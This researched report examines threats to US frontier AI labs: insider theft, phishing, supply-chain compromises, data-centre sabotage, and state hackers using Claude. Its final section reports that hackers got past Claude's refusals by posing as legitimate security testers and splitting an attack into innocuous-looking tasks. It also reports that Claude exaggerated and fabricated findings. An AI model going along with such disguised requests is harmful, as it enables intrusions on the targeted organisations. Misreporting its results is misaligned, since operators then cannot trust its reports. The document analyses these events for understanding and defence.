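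Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Google's work against insider threats had been "horrific". Ding's own publicity eventually exposed him. A spy working for an intelligence service would have no reason to seek publicity on a stage in Beijing, and some methods, such as the recording device found at OpenAI in October 2026, leave no uploads to search.

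### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

The prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each crime for each category of secrets. To prove theft, they had to show that he intended someone other than Google to benefit economically, and that he knew or intended that the theft would harm Google. To prove espionage, they had to show that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent connected to one. Each count of theft carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison and a $250,000 fine, and each count of espionage carries a maximum of 15 years and $5 million.

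A person acting entirely on his own initiative can commit economic espionage. Ding asked the court to dismiss the charges on the grounds that no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused in June 2025 because the law doesn't require government sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. According to PYMNTS, prosecutors also didn't have to show that a government had received the secrets, and the judge suggested that a "benefit" could include a strategic or reputational advantage.

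Prosecutors built their case about Ding's intentions on his plans for Zhisuan:

- In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies encouraging AI development.
- Around December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai. He wrote that his product would help give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".
- A company memo from December planned to sell services to government agencies and universities.
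- Ding had looked for state-linked partners. He reported that Lingang Group, a state-owned company, would invest 10 million yuan, and would add computing power and project support if the founder of MiraclePlus took part. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker.

This is good evidence that Ding wanted business from the Chinese state by late 2023, but much weaker evidence of what he wanted when he was uploading the files, because the uploads had ended in May.

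Ding's lawyers described him as an engineer who took notes for his own use and, like many people in Silicon Valley, planned a start-up before leaving his job. They argued that the documents weren't valuable enough to be trade secrets. One of the lawyers, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone, or had opened them after uploading them.

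The jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. An FBI official then said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". That went beyond the verdict, since the jury didn't have to decide whether the Chinese government had asked him to do anything.

### The acquittal, the sentence and the appeals

Ding's lawyers asked Judge Chhabria to overturn the verdict, and the timing of the evidence became the main issue. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intentions in April from his actions in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with the state as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download in December 2023, when he was seeking state partners, was part of the same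 continuing crime.

Chhabria answered that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences". So the espionage case may have failed partly because of how prosecutors argued it, not only because the evidence was thin.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), says the trial gave no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give the secrets to officials. It says the trial "merely suggested" that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

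Prosecutors still asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). The defence wanted three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, but the judge thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

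The government has appealed to reinstate Ding's espionage convictions, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding has appealed his theft conviction, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. A higher court could restore the espionage verdict without a second trial because the jury had convicted him.

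On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus, under a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7 percent of Zhisuan in return for capital. Both accounts could be true if MiraclePlus never paid. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets.

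### The link to the Chinese state

On the public evidence, Ding's theft belongs in the lowest of the four grades, "merely to the state's benefit". China's government stood to gain from better AI infrastructure, but nobody has shown that it ordered the theft, paid for it or knew about it. Some officials and state-owned companies heard his sales pitch and might have wondered how he intended to "replicate" Google's platform, but that would not mean they knew he had taken the files.

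The talent programme doesn't raise the grade either, because Ding applied about seven months after the uploads ended and there is no sign that the programme had approached him earlier. US prosecutors say such programmes offer salaries and research funds to people who bring foreign research to China, which could tempt someone to steal.

Even if the government wins its appeal, the theft would not count as state-backed in the sense used here, because a restored conviction would establish what Ding intended or knew, but not that any Chinese official took part.

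## Remote intrusions and phishing aimed at OpenAI

Linwei Ding could read Google's files because he worked with them as an employee, but several publicly known incidents at OpenAI involved outsiders. A hacker read the company's internal messages in 2023, a suspected Chinese group sent malicious emails to its staff in 2024, and in 2026 it ran software that North Korean hackers had tampered with. Only the emails look like a foreign group's attempt to break into OpenAI specifically.

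### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's messages

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024, citing two anonymous people familiar with the incident, in a story The Star reprinted as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

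According to these people, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its AI. The hacker therefore probably didn't take model weights, but may have seen algorithmic secrets, because researchers would explain new methods to each other on a staff forum. The Times didn't report which technologies they had been discussing, how much the hacker copied or how the hacker got in, so outsiders can't judge how much a rival could have learned.

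OpenAI's executives told employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). They decided not to tell the public because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners. By that standard, a lab could lose its most valuable research without announcing it, as long as its customers' and partners' data was safe.

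The company didn't tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either. Its executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the breach a threat to national security.

Some employees were more worried, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical programme manager, who sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He said it was for leaking other information, and he called the dismissal politically motivated. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his departure.

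The memo probably helps explain why people might remember the breach as a Chinese attack. But Aschenbrenner was warning about what a foreign government could do, and his warning makes sense even if the hacker was a private individual, because if one person could get into the company's messages, an intelligence service presumably could too. Fortune (2024) also reported that the hacker was not thought to be associated with a foreign government, so the public evidence does not support listing the breach as a state attack.

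A government could still have been involved, because OpenAI's belief covers only known ties and the company hasn't published the evidence for it. OpenAI also didn't report the breach to the FBI, which could have compared the hacker's methods with those of known foreign groups. The breach doesn't fit any of the four grades of state link, because no public evidence shows that a government ordered it, knew of it or received anything from it.

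In 2024, some people in the industry thought the theft of a whole model would do limited harm. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else owned her company's latest technology. It would be harder to say this now that US officials have warned about AI and encryption. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (Gupta, 2026) links that warning to software that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed.

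### SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff

In May 2024 someone outside OpenAI warned the company that hackers were sending malicious emails to some employees' work and personal addresses. This is spear phishing, in which an attacker writes to chosen people and tries to trick them into opening a file or giving up a password. *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) reports that OpenAI disclosed the attempt on 9 October. The company's own account, *SweetSpecter* (OpenAI, 2024), attributes the emails to SweetSpecter, a "suspected China-based adversary".

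The hackers posed as ChatGPT users who needed help. They attached an archive called "some problems.zip", which contained a Windows shortcut file. An employee who opened the shortcut would have seen a document listing what looked like error messages from ChatGPT. In the background, the file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an intruder control a computer remotely. SweetSpecter could have run commands, taken screenshots and copied files.

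The email security company Proofpoint investigated the same campaign, and its *Security Brief* describes fewer than ten targets, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it doesn't name. The organisation was almost certainly OpenAI, because the attachment's name, the month and the group all match OpenAI's account, and OpenAI credits Proofpoint with the image of the email it published. The senders also asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel", perhaps hoping that a recipient would pass the message to an engineer with better access.

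OpenAI contacted the employees and found that its existing security controls had stopped the emails before they reached any work inbox. It didn't say separately what happened to the emails sent to personal accounts, which a company's filters normally don't cover. But it said the attempts to compromise employees' accounts had failed, and reported no infected computers or stolen data.

OpenAI's filters worked, but its account suggests that it learned about the campaign from the tip. A filter can discard a suspicious email without anyone realising that a spying group sent it. The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI did not identify the source of the tip, describing it only as credible and as having a "security team". That sounds more like another company than an intelligence agency. If so, a lab can get a useful warning about a foreign group without a classified briefing.

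The tip also led OpenAI to ChatGPT accounts that used the same infrastructure as the campaign. Their users had asked, among other things, what to name an attachment so that filters wouldn't block it. OpenAI banned the accounts and judged that its models had given the group only what it could have found in public sources.

### How strong is the link to China?

The link to China rests mainly on language and tools. Security researchers at Cisco Talos, who first described SugarGh0st in November 2023, thought its operators spoke Chinese. Proofpoint found the same traces of the language in earlier campaigns, but said it had no further intelligence to support the attribution. SugarGh0st is a customised version of Gh0stRAT, an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. This evidence doesn't show who employed the hackers, and someone else could have used the same tools.

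SweetSpecter's choice of targets is better evidence of espionage. Proofpoint had seen the group target an American telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body, as well as the AI experts. Criminals looking for money would usually have easier options. Proofpoint thought the group was likely seeking non-public information about generative AI, but said it couldn't tie the campaigns to a specific state objective with high confidence.

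Proofpoint also noted that the campaign coincided with a Reuters report of 8 May 2024 about American plans to limit Chinese access to generative AI. It suggested that such limits might push China-aligned hackers to target people who had the technology. However, Proofpoint's list of malicious files shows that the attachment was first observed that same day. If the article prompted the hackers, they would have had to react within hours, although they could have known about the policy debate earlier.

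SweetSpecter's targets make it plausible that the group worked for a government, but neither OpenAI nor Proofpoint said that the Chinese government had run, paid or directed it. "Suspected China-based" describes where the hackers probably worked. The case is good evidence that a group interested in governments also wanted to get into OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the Chinese government was behind the attempt.

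### The Axios library compromise

Axios is a free software library that programmers use to send requests over the web. It is unrelated to the news site Axios. Programmers download it from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 70 million downloads a week, while Google estimated over 100 million for just one of the two affected branches.

On 31 March 2026 attackers used the library to distribute malware. Google's security researchers Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, and Microsoft described how they did it:

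1. The attackers published a harmless package called plain-crypto-js, to give it a history on npm, and then a malicious update.
2. They took over the account of an Axios maintainer and released two new versions of the library. These left the Axios code unchanged but required plain-crypto-js.
3. When a computer installed either version, npm automatically ran a script in plain-crypto-js. The script downloaded a backdoor, which gave the attackers remote control of the machine.
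4. The script then deleted itself and put a clean file in place of the one that had triggered it.

The attackers added the malicious package to the two versions within about three hours. Programs that used Axios could keep working normally, so their users had little reason to notice it.

OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) confirms that an automated workflow for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran the malicious version of Axios during that time. The workflow had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that apps such as ChatGPT and Codex come from OpenAI. *OpenAI flags software supply chain scare* (2026), from the news site Axios, explains that the hackers could have used a stolen certificate to make fake OpenAI apps look genuine.

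OpenAI concluded that the malware had "likely" failed to extract the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow loaded the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway and told Mac users to update their apps by 8 May. It also hired an outside forensics company and found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data, compromised its systems or intellectual property, or altered its software. That doesn't rule out a compromise, especially since the malware deletes its own traces, but OpenAI also checked every use of the certificate to get an app approved by Apple and found nothing unexpected.

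OpenAI blamed a misconfigured workflow. Part of it followed a label that could point to new code at any time, instead of a fixed version. The company also hadn't set a minimum age for new packages. Even a one-day wait would probably have blocked the malicious versions, which were only hours old.

### North Korea's part in it, and OpenAI's

Larsen and colleagues attributed the attack to UNC1069, a financially motivated group with links to North Korea. The backdoor was an updated version of one the group had used before, and the attackers' servers had connections to the group's earlier operations. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, called it a "suspected North Korean threat actor" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026). Microsoft calls the group Sapphire Sleet and describes it as a "North Korean state actor" that mainly steals cryptocurrency. The attribution is fairly strong because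 Google and Microsoft agree on the group, but Microsoft is more definite about the group's relationship with the government.

OpenAI did not name an attacker in its statement. The public evidence of North Korean involvement came from Google and Microsoft, although the wording in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Identifies Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool Axios* (2026) could suggest that OpenAI itself had suspected North Korea.

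There is no sign that the hackers infected Axios to reach OpenAI. A huge number of organisations use the library, and the hackers usually target cryptocurrency. If Microsoft is right about the group, this was a state-backed supply-chain attack that happened to reach a frontier lab. OpenAI was one of many victims, and the hackers may never have realised that their code had briefly run there.

Such an attack could still endanger a lab. Thieves who compromise thousands of computers can search them afterwards, and a group that works for a government could pass on anything it had no interest in itself. Larsen and colleagues warned that hundreds of thousands of stolen passwords, keys and similar secrets might be circulating after this and other recent supply-chain attacks, and that thieves could use them to break into more systems.

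### The TanStack attack

Six weeks later OpenAI disclosed a worse incident of the same kind. Attackers had tampered with TanStack, another open-source library, and infected two employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) confirms that the attackers got into some of the company's internal code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials, such as passwords or access keys. The repositories contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace them again. It found no evidence that the attackers had used the credentials or taken intellectual property.

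OpenAI had been introducing stricter controls on new packages in stages since the Axios attack, and the two devices didn't have the new settings yet. According to the company, those settings would have prevented the download.

OpenAI did not attribute the TanStack attack to any state or group. The method does not suggest a state either, because criminals also use it. Larsen and colleagues note that shortly before the Axios attack, a group known as TeamPCP had poisoned several software projects to steal credentials and extort money. The TanStack case shows why the seriousness of a breach should not be treated as evidence of who was behind it. OpenAI confirmed that thieves took something in that attack, in May, which has not been publicly linked to a government. It found no confirmed loss from the Axios attack, which Google and Microsoft traced to North Korea.

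### What other labs have disclosed

Outsiders know about the 2023 breach only because two people spoke to a reporter, and about the two supply-chain attacks partly because OpenAI had to ask Mac users to update their apps. A lab that lost only research notes would have no such need to tell its customers. We therefore can't infer from these cases whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has suffered a similar intrusion, or conclude from OpenAI's longer list of known incidents that attackers prefer it.

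Anthropic warned in the documents for its 2026 stock market listing that state-sponsored hackers or insiders could gain access to its models and other intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies preparing to sell shares normally list a wide range of possible risks, so the warning is weak evidence of an actual break-in.

Constantin reports that the filing also describes people using false identities to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the company expects more to try. This confirms attempts to get inside the company, though through hiring rather than hacking. The passage Constantin quotes doesn't identify the applicants or link them to a government, and people also lie about who they are simply to get a well-paid job.

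Other reports about Anthropic can be mistaken for accounts of break-ins. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) is about hackers and Chinese companies that misused Claude through accounts. The assessment that Gupta describes concerns whether OpenAI and Anthropic could withstand an attack by a capable state, and doesn't establish that one has broken in. Claims that foreign services have already "penetrated" the labs need evidence of an intrusion.

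### What each case proves

| Case | Attacker | Access gained | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging breach, 2023 | Unidentified; OpenAI believed it was a private individual | Internal messaging systems | Details about the design of OpenAI's technologies |
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | Suspected China-based group; no proven government link | None reported | None reported |
| Axios, 2026 | North Korean group, according to Google and Microsoft | Malware ran in the process for signing Mac apps | None confirmed |
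| TanStack, 2026 | OpenAI named nobody | Two employees' devices and some code repositories | A limited number of credentials |

No case in the table proves that a government stole secrets from OpenAI. The hacker who took design details in 2023 had no known ties to a state, and the North Korean group was probably looking for money. SweetSpecter comes closest to the threat officials describe, because it targeted a few people connected to the company and likely wanted unpublished information about AI. But OpenAI reported that the emails failed, and the public evidence doesn't establish who the senders worked for.

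## The 2025 report on AI data centres: theft and sabotage

In April 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*. The firm's founders, the brothers Harris and Harris (2025), wrote that America's frontier labs are all "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that China's ruling Communist Party has spies or hackers inside every one. This is a far stronger claim than the known cases at OpenAI support. The brothers also argued that a foreign state could cheaply disable the data centres where the labs train and run their models. TIME described two previously unreported attacks on such sites, which the brothers said they had learned about during their research.

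### How the authors worked

Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent 12 months on the report and interviewed more than 100 people, including former special-forces soldiers, intelligence professionals, former government hackers, lab researchers and data-centre builders. They wanted to know what it would take for the US government to back a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They were concerned that existing weaknesses could ruin such a project, but they didn't argue for or against starting one.

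In November 2024 the brothers and former special-forces and intelligence specialists visited a data centre that housed AI equipment for a major cloud company. The specialists looked at the site as attackers would, asking who had made the fire alarms and which company had built the site. The brothers later interviewed people responsible for security at AI data centres that the big cloud companies run themselves.

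One visit can reveal a serious weakness but not how common it is. The authors found that security practices vary widely between sites, but they told TIME that even the most advanced data centres under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to the same attacks.

According to the authors, the unredacted report circulated inside the Trump White House. The White House didn't respond to TIME's request for comment, so we don't know who read the report or whether they believed it. The authors blacked out techniques, components and many recommendations in the public version.

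### The two incidents

The 2025 report describes two attacks. In one, someone attacked a leading US technology company's AI data centre and stole intellectual property. In the other, someone attacked a particular component at a similar site. The attack failed, but if it had succeeded, it would have shut down the whole site for months. Both accounts come from conversations with national security officials and data-centre operators.

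TIME gave no dates and didn't identify the companies, the attackers, the stolen material or the component. It also didn't say whether the failed attack was physical or came through a computer network. The public version of the report leaves out both incidents, and no company or government agency appears to have confirmed either.

TIME didn't say that China was responsible, although most of its article is about China. Criminals steal intellectual property too, and the stolen material could have been anything from model weights to a customer's files. We also don't know how directly the report's sources knew about the incidents. An operator describing an attack on his own site would be a much better source than an official repeating what he had heard. Because no attacker was named, neither incident fits any of the four grades of state link.

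### A $20,000 attack on a $2 billion site

The sabotage argument rests mostly on two people's estimates. A special-forces operator thought an attacker could destroy a key part of a data centre's infrastructure for under $20,000. When asked how long it would then take to get the site running again, its head of security replied, "A year? Six months at least." The report puts the cost of the attack at $20,000 to $30,000 and the value of the site at $2 billion.

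The $2 billion site is worth 100,000 times the cost of a $20,000 attack, or about 67,000 times the cost of a $30,000 one. But most of the site would survive, so these ratios overstate the damage. If the site has a useful life of five years, an outage of six to twelve months would waste a tenth to a fifth of its value, or $200 million to $400 million. Even without counting repairs, the attacker would do roughly $7,000 to $20,000 of damage for every dollar spent.

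The $20,000 estimate is also too low for the whole operation. The operator assumed that the attacker already had the necessary parts, and his figure doesn't appear to cover training, reconnaissance or failed attempts. A government might have more to lose from retaliation than from the expense. China could presumably afford to spend a thousand times as much, so the low price matters more for criminals and small groups than for China, which has more reason to worry about getting caught. The report seems to support this view, since it calls for defences strong enough that investigators could identify anyone who got through them.

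Fixing this weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, according to the report. That is at least ten times what the attacker would spend, but a tiny fraction of what the site is worth. The report doesn't say whether the owner has fixed it.

Destroying a data centre wouldn't necessarily destroy the model, because the lab could keep a copy of the weights elsewhere. But according to the report, sabotage could make the weights easier to steal, because a lab that lost its most secure site in the middle of a race would have to stop work or move to a less secure one. The report predicts that China will wait until an American lab is close to superintelligence, then steal its model, sabotage its data centres and finish the work itself. Some of the security specialists interviewed for the report, including former NSA officers, considered theft followed by sabotage the most likely outcome if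 nothing changed. The public version contains no evidence that China has such a plan.

### Parts made in China

Data-centre operators told the authors that some parts they need have no supplier outside China. China could tamper with these parts or delay their delivery.

The authors say that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations, which supply data centres with power, contain Chinese-made components that someone could use for sabotage. They also say that Chinese-made transformers are known to have contained hidden electronics, but their only source is a news story from CBN, a Christian broadcaster. This is not nearly enough evidence to establish that China has prepared to sabotage American data centres.

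Delays are a risk even if nobody has tampered with anything. Many critical parts already have waiting lists of several years, so a damaged site could stay closed until a Chinese factory delivered a replacement. The authors predicted that delivery times would "lengthen mysteriously" as China quietly kept parts for its own data centres. This is hard to test, because the worldwide rush to build data centres would lengthen the waits anyway, and the authors acknowledged that buyers would probably blame ordinary demand.

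Buying from other countries would give only limited protection. ASPEED, a company in Taiwan, makes about 70 percent of the small chips that monitor servers' temperature, power and network connections. These chips keep working when the server is off and have unusually deep access to its hardware. The report says Chinese intelligence is probably already targeting ASPEED, but offers no evidence that it has succeeded. It estimates that moving production of critical parts to the United States or its allies would take years.

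Officials have since responded to some of these risks. US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are getting into critical-infrastructure networks so they can disrupt them in a future crisis, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale. That warning covers infrastructure in general, but in 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards for the US government, published draft security recommendations specifically for AI data centres. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that private companies wouldn't have to follow them, and that other agencies are banning some foreign-made equipment.

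### What insiders said about the labs

Gladstone was already collecting complaints about the labs' security before the 2025 report. For an earlier investigation coordinated with the State Department, it interviewed insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Jeremie Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers worked on their laptops at the nearest Starbucks. His brother described a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched the lab's own. This was poor reasoning, since a government that had stolen a model could use it in secret.

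The 2025 report includes a former OpenAI researcher's claim that the company's security had two flaws. One could have given people access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out undetected. He said the company had left the flaws unfixed for months, even though staff had recorded the second one in internal documents and messages. He didn't say that anyone had stolen weights. OpenAI told TIME that it wasn't clear what the claims referred to, and that they seemed outdated.

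Claims of actual theft are even less detailed. Edouard Harris said in 2024 that American AI work was "just being stolen on a routine basis", and the brothers later wrote that, according to lab insiders, states were regularly stealing model weights, but they have published no examples. They quote a researcher on a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all its work. Staff seem to have had little faith in their lab's security, but the word "probably" suggests they were guessing about the spying.

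The report also says that Chinese intelligence pressures people of Chinese origin abroad, including some US citizens, by threatening their relatives in China. One source, repeating what a resident assistant had told counterintelligence staff, said that Chinese students at a Berkeley dormitory panicked after a power cut because they couldn't make a compulsory check-in. Nothing in the story connects the students to an AI lab.

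### How reliable is the report?

The claim that China has penetrated all the labs comes largely from one unnamed former defence official with long experience in counterintelligence. He may have seen classified evidence, or he may have reasoned from the general capabilities of China's spies. A former senior intelligence official made a more specific claim, that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students in China. That would be a serious loss of algorithmic secrets, but he described the cases as non-public, so outsiders can't check them.

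The report isn't always careful with the public cases, where its claims can be checked. It says that a former Google engineer passed stolen secrets to Chinese companies. This appears to be Linwei Ding, and at his trial, which came after the report, prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone. The report also calls the group that emailed OpenAI's staff "Diplomatic Specter", although the OpenAI report it links to calls the group SweetSpecter. It presents the emails as Chinese spying without mentioning how uncertain the link to the Chinese government is. The claims that outsiders can't check may be similarly overstated.

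Gladstone also has a commercial interest, because a government that worries more about AI security is likely to need more advice about it. Gladstone offers further briefings at several points in the report. But its government work probably helped it reach people who wouldn't talk to a reporter. The State Department, which had worked with it on the 2024 investigation, said Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the US government's views and was one of many sources the department might use.

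In an independent opinion for TIME, Greg Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, pointed out that criminal gangs had hacked into Nvidia and reached its intellectual property, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable. His argument supports the view that the labs are vulnerable but doesn't confirm either incident. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, accepted much of their account but thought that securing a national project would require so many compromises that the United States should try to cooperate with China instead.

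The report's strongest evidence is first-hand, from the site visit and a live demonstration in which someone worked out the architecture of a small AI model from the power its hardware consumed. Stealing a frontier model's weights this way would be far harder, and others have argued that such signals carry too little data. The report says some states may be able to do it under certain conditions, but it redacts the passage that might explain why.

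### Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Less than a year after the report, a government openly attacked data centres. According to Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers*, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded with drones and missiles against the Gulf states. On 1 March the drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon confirmed two in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and a drone landing nearby had damaged the third, in Bahrain.

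Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centres caused outages in banking and payments, according to Kahn (2026). Iran said it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure deliberately, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. The Uptime Institute, which advises on data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

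On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies in the region, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. A day later there were reports of another strike on Amazon's Bahrain site, and Amazon didn't immediately comment, according to Verdict's *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*. In July the Guards said they had completely destroyed the site with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American attack on a nuclear project. Bahrain had not responded when Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* was published. Mediafax's *Nu doar rafinăriile sunt bombardate*, a Romanian summary of CNN's reporting, says satellite images show extensive damage, which is less than the total destruction the Guards claimed.

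The evidence of state responsibility is much stronger for the March strikes than for the two incidents TIME described, because the cloud company confirmed the damage and Iran accepted responsibility. The strikes therefore belong in the highest grade, "run by the state". However, they were acts of war against a cloud company, and there is no sign that Iran was after a frontier lab's models. Iran said the data centres served the American armed forces and intelligence agencies. Mediafax reports that the United States also struck a data centre in Iran.

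The aftermath of the March strikes suggests that Gladstone's estimate of six to twelve months offline was realistic. More than six months later, Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly out of service, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Fires had damaged the buildings, and the water used to put them out did even more harm. The comparison isn't exact, since Amazon was making repairs in a war zone and the Bahrain site reportedly came under attack again.

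At least one frontier lab, OpenAI, may already have changed its plans. It had agreed to be the first tenant of a new data-centre complex in the Emirates and to take about one of its five gigawatts, which would cost at least $50 billion by the Journal's estimate. AI data centres tend to be much larger than Amazon's, which makes them easier to hit. OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, people familiar with the matter told the Journal, and Emirati officials were discussing whether to build data centres underground.

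## State hackers using the labs' own models

State hackers may need only a customer account to use a lab's model, whereas stealing one takes a long and risky operation, and bombing the data centre that runs it is an act of war. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it described as a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to break into other organisations. In April 2026 a private online group gained access to a model that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners. Two months later the US government barred all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Only the first of these events was a reported state attack, and that attribution relies largely on Anthropic's own account.

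### Why a state might prefer an account

A state that uses a lab's model through an account doesn't need the chips and engineers that a stolen model requires, and access can be cheap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab found that Chinese resellers known as "transfer stations" offered Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price.

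Hackers would take a risk by buying from resellers, though. Some resellers rely on stolen credentials or swap in a different model. Some also collect customers' prompts and the model's answers to sell as training data, which could expose a spying team's list of targets.

A lab can monitor an account and close it, but a state may not mind if it can open another. For its most sensitive operations, the state would probably rather run a stolen or openly published model on its own machines.

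### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and named the group behind it GTG-1002. The company's account, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes about 30 targets in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can run programs and carry out long tasks, and connected it to ordinary hacking tools. An attack went roughly like this:

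1. A person chose the target.
2. Claude mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses, often working on several targets at once.
3. Claude wrote code to exploit a weakness and tested whether it would work. A person reviewed the findings and approved the attack.
4. Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials and worked out which systems they opened. People authorised their use on especially sensitive systems.
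5. Claude searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. A person decided what to take.
6. Claude kept records throughout, so that the hackers could stop and resume or pass the work to someone else.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work, so the hackers disguised it. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and they split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked harmless alone. Real security testers make such requests too, so a lab can't simply block them all. The scale and persistence of the activity eventually exposed the hackers.

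Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and said the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, but it named none of them. The hackers took credentials, system settings and sensitive operational data, and had Claude search one technology company's databases for proprietary information. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it thought appropriate and worked with the authorities.

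### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work by itself. In one of the company's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the person needed 5 to 20 minutes. In both examples, the person contributed at most about 14 percent of the total time.

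But those minutes included the most important decisions, such as whether to attack and what to steal. The percentage measures labour, so it is weak evidence of who was in charge. Somebody also had to build the software that divided up the tasks and tracked the results, and it is unclear whether Anthropic counted that work.

Anthropic's estimate of the human share of the work may be too low, because Anthropic can see only what happens on Claude. The hackers may have done a lot of work elsewhere, since they had to check Claude's results. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and "discoveries" that were public information.

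Anthropic cited the speed of the requests, at times several operations per second, as evidence of autonomy. No person types that fast, but ordinary scanning programs are just as quick, so the speed shows little more than automation. Better evidence is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material for the hackers rather than telling them how to analyse it.

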